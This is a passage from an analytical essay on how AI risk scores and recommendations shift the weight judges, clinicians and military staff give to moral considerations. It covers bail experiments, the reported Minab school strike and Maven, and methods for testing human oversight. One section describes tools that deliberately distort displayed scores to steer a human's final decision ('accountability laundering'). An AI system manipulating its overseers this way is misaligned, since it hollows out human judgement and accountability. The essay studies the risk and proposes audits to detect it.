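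Some of this influence is compatible with good moral reasoning. One participant who had thought an option "categorically wrong" took seriously the AI's argument that saving five people might be right, as people do when a friend gives them a good argument. The unexplained answers had less influence, which suggests that people were at least partly responding to the reasons. In interviews, participants who heard no reasons tended to dismiss the AI as badly trained or as a "soulless machine".

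On the other hand, people may simply trust an AI that sounds knowledgeable about philosophy. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the AI give bad reasons as well as good ones, and by having a person give the same reasons as the AI, but Venerina and colleagues did neither. If bad reasons worked just as well, people would be deferring to the AI, and if a person's reasons worked as well as the AI's, the AI would have no special influence.

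Their experiment has other limits. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice and, unlike a real language model, could not answer questions or respond to what participants said. They are also inconsistent about which way the AI moved people. In the methods section they describe the scripted answers as deontological, meaning that they follow moral rules whatever the consequences, but in the discussion they write that the AI moved people towards utilitarian answers, which aim for the best overall result. Few people ever have to decide whom to sacrifice, so people's views on such cases may be easier to change than a judge's views on bail.

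Venerina and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Krügel and colleagues, in which people tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had influenced them. This is another reason to doubt people's accounts of what influenced their decisions.

### Whether moral skill fades

A tool might do no harm in any single case and still make people worse at moral judgement over ten years. In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor called this "moral deskilling". Vallor argues that moral judgement is a skill people learn through practice, so technology that takes over the practice can weaken the skill. People who start their careers with the tool may be most at risk. A new judge who has always been given a score may never learn to sentence without one, whereas an experienced judge may have already sentenced thousands of people that way.

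*The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making* (Poszler and Lange, 2024) reviews 45 publications, in which researchers expect moral deskilling to be one of the long-term effects on society. For individual users, the same publications emphasise benefits, including better deliberation. A tool could point out morally relevant facts that people overlook and errors in their logic. Some philosophers have proposed software that would act like a tutor, leading people through their own thinking without telling them what to do.

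Poszler and Lange think the effect depends largely on whether a tool guides thinking or supplies the outcome. That seems right, and it suggests that risk scores threaten moral skill less than recommendations do. A judge who routinely accepts recommendations practises neither predicting the risk nor deciding whether it justifies jail. A judge who gets only a score still has to make that decision, and so keeps practising it. If the score saves time on prediction, the judge may even practise weighing reasons more carefully.

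It can be hard to tell whether automated advice is helping people or making them dependent on it. Suppose a hospital's software reminds doctors to ask whether a patient would accept severe side effects to live longer. Doctors who used to forget will now ask, which is an improvement. After a few years, though, some may ask only when the reminder appears, and miss wishes the software does not list, such as a patient's hope to be well enough for a daughter's wedding. A study of this hospital could find either help or dependence, depending on when it was done.

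There is very little long-term evidence on whether people who use automated advice keep reasoning morally and feel responsible. The drone and dilemma experiments each measured people's responses during a single session. Virginia's courts offer a longer record, which doesn't suggest that judges grew more dependent on the tool. They rejected most of its advice to spare people jail or prison, and did so more often as the years passed. They also remained lenient towards young defendants. But judges who ignore most of a tool's advice are unlikely to lose their skills by using it, so Virginia is a poor test of what happens to people who follow such advice closely.

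A better test would take a tool away from people who had relied on it for years and compare their decisions with the ones they made before they had it. Researchers can do this for radiologists by counting missed tumours. They can't check a judge's decisions about mercy against a list of right answers, so they would have to measure something narrower, such as whether judges still notice that a defendant has a child and still treat similar parents alike.

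### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, Tomahawk missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), though other counts differ. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. The school operated openly and had its own website.

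O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility and that by 26 November the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials who were involved in the Pentagon's investigation or had heard about it.

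These officials told reporters that the military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but had recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. The old classification went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data to help commanders choose and plan strikes. The system recommended the site as a target for the first day.

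The officials blamed reliance on AI, among other things. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear why. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to several minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the school site.

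According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir says it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software failed. After the strike, the company added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the reporters Manson and Chang, in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played in the strike. He said Anthropic's principle is that "a human makes the final decision", that he thought it had been obeyed, and that the strike showed why it was important.

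Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame for the Minab school strike because people had maintained the outdated data, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school on its own. Militaries made such mistakes before they had tools like Maven. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, partly because their display did not show whether the plane was climbing or descending.

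The wrong database entry could also have misled a slower, human process, but that process would have given more people time to look at a recent photograph. The public evidence doesn't show whether they would have looked. The officials don't know whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have raised questions about the site.

### Whose failure Minab was

If the officials are right, the failure at Central Command looks more like weak automation bias than strong, because staff trusted Maven to catch problems and did not check for themselves. O'Connor also mentions reports of ignored warnings. If someone saw a warning about the school and trusted Maven over it, that would be strong automation bias and a more serious charge, but the officials do not describe anyone doing so.

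The failure to check the Minab target may not have been automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues use that term only when the person could reasonably have checked. The analyst's note from 2019 was in a separate system, so the people approving targets may have had no practical way to find it. The satellite images and the school's website were much easier to find, but only for someone with time to look. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that analysts using Lavender, a system that produced lists of targets for the Israeli military in Gaza, sometimes spent only seconds on each target. They argue that, to the extent that analysts had no time to verify a target, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use of the system rather than from automation bias. That makes whoever set the pace responsible. The staff's share of the blame for Minab therefore depends on how long they had for each target,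 which the Pentagon has not disclosed.

The case also shows how people can fail to take responsibility without trying to avoid it. Some of the military's staff thought the software would detect bad data, while the software company thought the government was responsible for the data. Each could believe that someone else was checking it, and a commander who gave final approval could believe that the checks had been done. Amodei may well be right that a human made the final decision, but this protects people only if that human has the time and information to say no.

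Minab is weaker evidence that tools crowd out moral considerations. Staff apparently made the factual error of believing the building was a military base. As far as anyone has reported, nobody weighed the children's lives against the value of the target and gave them too little weight. Most of the people whose job was to think about civilians were gone because officials had chosen to cut their posts, not because of the software.

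Crowding out is more plausible at the level of the whole campaign. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the project that produced Maven, similarly fears that officers will use the time AI could save them to make more decisions rather than to think longer about each one. A count of targets is easy to report and compare from one day to the next, but it leaves out civilians who are alive because someone took longer to check. Central Command announced 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get AI tools with features to prevent such harm because they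 rarely ask for them.

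## What design and testing can do to protect the neglected considerations

Buyers who do ask for such features can choose from several. Some aim to restore weight to the considerations a tool leaves out. Others make it easier to disagree with the tool, or prompt people to think for longer. Researchers have mostly tested whether these features make decisions more accurate, so it is often unclear whether they would protect the weight people give to liberty, need or mercy.

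### Showing what the score leaves out

If people neglect whatever has no number, the obvious remedy is to give it one. In Chang and colleagues' promotion experiment, people who saw numbers for both considerations chose much like people who saw no numbers. A bail judge might therefore see the chance that a defendant will lose their job if jailed next to the chance that they will miss court if released.

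Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues (2020), in *Slippery scales*, tried something similar with punishment. They asked 234 Americans to choose a juvenile detention sentence of up to six years for a 17-year-old who had sold methamphetamine. Some participants read that each year in custody would prevent three violent crimes. Some read that each year would cost taxpayers $148,000, which could have paid for services that reduce reoffending. Others read both statements or neither. The cost statement cut sentences by about 28%, and the crime statement had no effect.

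This result doesn't fit well with the crowding-out view, which predicts that people will give longer sentences when they see a number for safety but none for the costs of punishment. The researchers suspected that people already think about safety when they punish and need reminding only of the costs. The figure of three crimes also came from a survey of people's guesses, so it may have added little to what participants already believed. A risk score usually gives new information about a particular defendant, so it could have a different effect.

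Reminders can work without numbers. In a second experiment, people who listed the costs of prison before sentencing gave shorter sentences than people who listed its benefits or unrelated words. Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues (2022), in *Nudges for Judges*, then asked 87 Minnesota state judges to sentence a fictional robber. Half of the judges saw a list, in words, of four likely effects of sending him to prison: an expense for taxpayers, a burden on his family, worse job prospects and a higher chance of further serious crimes. The judges who saw the list gave him 61.6 months on average, and the others gave him 65.2.

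That difference only just reached statistical significance, and the item about further crimes is about risk, so concern for the man and his family may explain only part of it. But both groups of judges agreed equally that such consequences should count, so the list seems to have reminded judges of something they already valued. This is good evidence that a display can bring a neglected moral consideration back into professionals' decisions, although these judges had no risk score to distract them.

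A list like this is easy to provide, but it mentions family even when the defendant has none, and judges may soon stop reading it. They would learn more from a sentence about a particular defendant's daughter and who could look after her. Someone has to collect that information, but Kentucky's pretrial officers were already interviewing defendants for the checklist and could have asked. Turning the information into a number is harder because there is no agreed measure of how a month without a parent affects a child, and a made-up figure could mislead the judge more than plain words would.

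### Scores without recommendations

Another option is a system that shows the risk but gives no advice. *Owning Decisions* calls such systems "descriptive" and notes that the information they provide can still favour some goals over others.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two formats. The researchers asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of calls to a crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and to send either medical help or the police. Sending the police can endanger a patient who isn't violent. Some participants got a recommendation, such as to call the police, while others saw only a flag for risk of violence. The researchers biased one version of the AI to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

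The table shows how much a recommendation or flag pointing to the police multiplied the odds that people would call them. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased AI | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased AI | 2.82 | 0.87* |
| Others, unbiased AI | 2.87 | 1.18* |
| Others, biased AI | 3.82 | 0.99* |

When clinicians saw biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were about 50% higher for African-American men than for white men, and for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When they saw biased flags instead, neither gap was significant. Part of this protection came from people ignoring the flags, since non-clinicians ignored the unbiased ones too. Clinicians did better, following the unbiased flags and disregarding the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest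 that clinicians found the biased AI unreasonable because it pointed to the police so often.

The experiment tested equality between groups, which is a moral consideration, but it did not test how much people cared about the patient's safety. Green and Chen's loan participants saw a score with no recommendation, and they still seem to have become more cautious. Removing the advice also removes any good it did. In Kentucky, the advice itself made judges more lenient.

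### Asking for the person's own judgement first

People may give their own view more weight if they commit to it before they see the machine's. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments by Green and Chen and by Fogliato and colleagues in which people followed advice less closely after first making a provisional judgement. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Buçinca and colleagues delayed the AI's explanations, showed them only on request, or withheld them until the person had decided. These changes reduced overreliance on the AI but did not eliminate it.

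These experiments were about accuracy, and a provisional prediction wouldn't necessarily protect anything else. A judge who writes down "35% risk" before seeing a score of 50% has recorded a belief about risk but no view about liberty. A court could instead ask the judge how high the risk would have to be to justify jailing this defendant. A judge who answers "50%, because of the child" and then detains the defendant at 40% would at least notice the inconsistency. Nobody appears to have tested this version. It would take time in every case, and a judge who starts with a prejudiced view may hold it more firmly after writing it down.

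### When a tool should give no advice

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a recommendation acts as a reference point, so the judge suffers a greater loss from a mistake made against the advice than from one made by following it. The judge therefore follows the advice too often, even when facts from the courtroom support a different decision. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can make a recommendation worse than none, which could not happen if the judge treated advice purely as information.

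An invented example shows why. With the earlier values, the harm of wrongly detaining someone is 35, the harm of wrongly releasing someone is 65, and the threshold for detention is a 35% risk. Suppose a tool rates 100 defendants at 36%, and the judge knows that they are close calls by the tool's estimate. In court, the judge learns things that lower the risk to 24% for 50 of them and raise it to 48% for the other 50. With no advice, the judge releases the safer 50 and detains the rest.

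Now suppose the tool recommends detaining all 100, and the judge counts an extra penalty of 75 whenever a release against this advice goes wrong. The threshold falls to 35/(35 + 65 + 75), or 20%, and the judge detains everyone.

| | Advice to detain | No advice |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, would have behaved | 64 | 26 |
| Released, then offended | 0 | 12 |
| Total cost of mistakes, leaving out the judge's personal cost | 2,240 | 1,690 |

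Withholding the advice reduces the loss by about a quarter, because the judge can act on what they learned in court. For defendants whom the tool puts at 90%, advice would do little harm, since a judge would rarely learn enough to justify release. A designer can withhold advice in close cases and keep it in clear ones. McLaughlin and Spiess show that, if silence carries no penalty of its own, a tool with a "don't know" option can always do at least as well as the judge alone or the tool alone. When people read a score as implicit advice, hiding some scores near the threshold can also help, even though it gives them less information.

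Their model is about a judge's private knowledge of risk, but withholding a recommendation would also make it easier for the judge to show mercy. If the judge raises the harm of detention to 50 for a child's only carer, the threshold for detention is 50%. Adding the same penalty of 75 would lower it to about 29%, so the judge would jail a carer with a 40% risk who would otherwise be released.

Advice to detain and advice to release can be treated differently. Judges mostly fear blame for releasing people, so advice to detain distorts their decisions more, and in the model it is generally better to give that advice less often. Advice to release may be worth keeping because it offsets the fear. How much this would help in a real court depends on how strong that fear is, which the model cannot determine.

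### Steering a decision through the advice

If people respond to advice in predictable ways, whoever writes the advice can use it to choose the outcome. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) works out how much designers could control final decisions if they built a tool to do that rather than to inform them.

In one example, a loan manager underrates high chances of repayment. When the tool displays 80%, the manager acts as though the chance were 67%. A tool that has learned this habit can display 94% so that the manager acts on the true figure of 80%. In another example, a judge is more lenient towards women. The tool displays 0.64 for a man and 0.27 for a woman so that both get the same decision, 0.4 on a scale where higher is more favourable.

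The designers have full control whenever they could display a number that would lead the judge to the decision they want. They can often work out the judge's habits from past cases, even if the tool gave only honest advice at the time. Xu and Dean assume that the tool knows the ideal decision and that the judge knows nothing the tool doesn't, so real control would be weaker. It also weakens if the judge realizes what the designers are doing. When the judge and the designers want different things and both know it, the advice can convey only a rough range, and if they disagree enough, it conveys nothing.

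In both examples, the method corrects a flaw in the human. But a vendor could use the same method to cancel a judge's leniency towards teenagers by displaying higher risks for them. The judge would still sign every order. Xu and Dean call this kind of arrangement "accountability laundering". The power to override does not protect a judge's values if someone else has chosen what the display shows in order to offset them.

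An auditor could catch false numbers by checking, separately for each group and each official, whether about 94% of the applicants shown as 94% likely to repay their loans do repay them. Accurate numbers can also steer people, through the choice of what to measure or where to put the cut-off for a recommendation. No accuracy check will detect the influence of those choices, so the public needs to know who made them and why.

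### Asking people for reasons

A tool can also prompt users to examine a recommendation before they act on it. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend software for this, called "reflection machines", which might point out that a patient is unusual or ask which values lie behind a choice. They also recommend "defeaters", which warn that an output may be unreliable. These help people catch errors, but only reflection machines are likely to bring up a neglected value.

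Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, showed six spine specialists a prototype that displayed predictions for treatments of chronic back pain along with questions, such as whether the patient's age of 47 was relevant and whether the prediction had changed the doctor's initial judgement. The specialists generally thought the questions would not help them reflect, because the questions covered things that doctors already considered or that mattered little. They thought the questions would be more useful as reminders at the end of a long day, and for novices.

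The specialists also said a good question should raise something outside their standard reasoning. That is difficult for this prototype because its designers based most of the questions on the tool's own inputs and predictions. Such questions won't uncover a patient's hope to be well enough to attend a daughter's wedding. A general question, such as "What matters to this patient that the prediction leaves out?", would need no data.

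The evidence for making people defend a decision is better. In *Punishment as a scarce resource*, Aharoni, Nahmias and colleagues (2023) asked 214 students to choose prison or probation for nine offenders. Half of the students first read that the prison was full and that they would have to justify any further prison sentences. Later, any student who had chosen prison for an offender had to justify it in writing or switch to probation. The table shows the share of offenders the students sent to prison.

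| | Before the request for reasons | After |
|---|---|---|
| No message about prison space | 76% | 70% |
| Message that the prison was full | 66% | 51% |

Only prison required an explanation, so some students may have switched to avoid writing one. The experiment can't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of effort. Students who did not agree that prison space should influence sentences showed the same pattern, which suggests that students' beliefs don't fully explain it.

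Requiring reasons for an option makes it less attractive. Jovchevski and colleagues make the same point about organisations that demand a long justification from anyone who departs from a tool's advice. A court that wants to favour liberty could require reasons only for detention, and should state that purpose openly.

Asking people for their reasons takes time. One minute of questions would use a fifth of a five-minute bail hearing. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines do not suit decisions made in seconds, and that people may learn to click through them. A court could ask the questions only in close cases, where the tool would give no advice anyway.

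### A test before deployment

Before a court starts to use a tool, it could test whether the tool shifts its judges' weights. Green and Chen's method, in which some people predict and others decide, can be adapted as follows:

1. Write case files in pairs that differ only in one moral consideration, such as whether the defendant is a child's only carer. Each judge sees one file from each pair.
2. Randomly assign judges to predict risk or to decide on detention, and to do so with or without the tool.
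3. Use the average prediction for each file, with and without the tool, as its perceived risk.
4. Estimate the perceived risk at which half of the deciding judges would detain, separately for carers and for people without dependants. The gap between these two figures is the number of points of risk that caring for a child offsets.
5. Compare the results with and without the tool.

The table gives invented results for one pair of files, assuming that judges' estimates of a defendant's risk have a standard deviation of 20 points. A real test would estimate the halfway points from many files with different levels of risk.

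| | No tool | Tool changes only beliefs | Tool also changes weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| Detained, no dependants | 69% | 50% | 50% |
| Detained, only carer | 40% | 23% | 40% |
| Risk at which half detain, no dependants | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Risk at which half detain, only carer | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Points of risk the child offsets | 15 | 15 | 5 |

In the middle column, judges detain fewer people because they think the risk is lower, and they give the child as much weight as before. In the last column, the tool has also cut the weight they give the child by two-thirds. A court that looked only at the share of carers who went to jail would see 40% both with and without the tool, and conclude that nothing had changed.

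Both halfway points could also fall by the same amount. The child would still offset 15 points, but judges would have become more reluctant to release anyone, just as Green and Chen's loan participants seem to have become more reluctant to approve applicants. The court should therefore check the halfway points as well as the gap between them.

Measuring a consideration in points of risk also addresses the main doubt about Green and Chen's bail result, because the halfway points don't move even if the tool reduces disagreement. Having a child may make a parent more likely to miss court. Asking judges to predict the risk for both versions of a file accounts for this, because the effect is counted as part of perceived risk.

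Predictors may also pay more attention to the tool than deciders do, as in the loan experiment, so the court should give both groups the same incentives. Nobody will be publicly blamed for a decision about an imaginary defendant, so the test will miss most of the effect of blame. To measure that effect, a court could introduce the score first and the recommendation some time later, then compare real decisions made before and after the recommendation was added. The weight people give each consideration may also change after months of using the tool, which is a reason to repeat the test.

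It also needs many decisions. By a rough calculation from the numbers in the table, the court would need about 800 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15 points to 5, and about 3,200 for a fall from 15 to 10. If each judge decided 30 cases, that would take about 27 judges for the larger fall and 107 for the smaller, plus the judges who only predict. The true figures would be higher, because one judge's decisions tend to resemble each other. Few counties have that many bail judges, so courts would have to pool their tests. Members of the public are easier to recruit, but they may not respond to the tool as judges do.

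### What compliance checks cover

Current proposals for checking human oversight are much less demanding. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that a human operator can take control of the system at any time. A judge would still pass this check even if automated advice had changed how much weight they gave to different considerations.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect testing to fall between checklists and experiments. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. It takes few resources, but an organisation could tick every box without effective oversight. An experiment would measure whether overseers notice bad outputs and correct them. It needs expert staff, its results may not carry over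 to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer.

They also point out that fairness has no agreed right answer to test against. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a similar obstacle to proving automation bias, since for many decisions it may be impossible to say what an unbiased person would have decided. The weight test partly avoids this difficulty because it compares judges who have the tool with judges who don't, which can reveal a change even if no one knows the right decision in any of the cases.

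*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until the EU's oversight duties take effect in late 2027, only contracts can settle whether human oversight is real. A court or hospital that buys a tool now could make payment depend on a test like this one.

### Who should set the weights

A test can show that a tool has cut the allowance judges make for a child from 15 points to 5, but someone has to decide whether 15 was right. There is a good case for giving that decision to a legislature or a public commission, because individual judges differ widely and may not notice when their own weights change. If no public body sets the weights, the tool's designers will influence them through the cut-offs and displays they choose, and voters will have no chance to object.

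McLaughlin and Spiess mostly assume that the designer and the judge agree about how harmful each mistake is. They note that when the designer and judge disagree, people's reluctance to depart from advice can move decisions closer to what the designer prefers. This is an advantage if the designer is carrying out a public decision, but a vendor who chose the cut-off alone would gain the same influence.

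Minnesota's sentencing guidelines show one way to set weights publicly. They recommend 58 to 81 months for the robbery in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment. Judges may depart from that range, but only eight of the 87 did. The list of harms still shortened sentences among the judges who stayed within the range. Guidelines therefore do not stop a display from influencing judges, but they usually limit how far it moves a sentence.

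The main objection to fixed weights is that they prevent mercy in individual cases. A schedule that allows 15 points for every sole carer gives the same allowance to a parent whose child has an operation on Thursday as to the parent of a healthy teenager. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who make grave decisions must justify them with reasons that apply to the particular case. Citing a fixed 15-point allowance hardly meets that requirement. Letting judges depart from the schedule helps, but a published weight may become a reference point, so a judge who shows more mercy than the schedule allows would risk more blame.

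A public body could answer much of this objection by setting minimum weights instead of exact ones. It might require that caring for a child offset at least 10 points of risk, and let judges give it more weight without extra paperwork. The tool in the last column of the table would then fail its test. The minimum would have to apply to averages over many cases, because we can't infer a judge's weights from a single decision.

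Minimum weights have drawbacks too. Giving more weight to having a child means releasing some riskier parents, which endangers their possible victims. That is another reason for elected politicians to set the minimums. Someone would still have to check that Black parents benefited from the extra leniency as much as white parents did. A minimum also protects only the reasons that someone thought to list.
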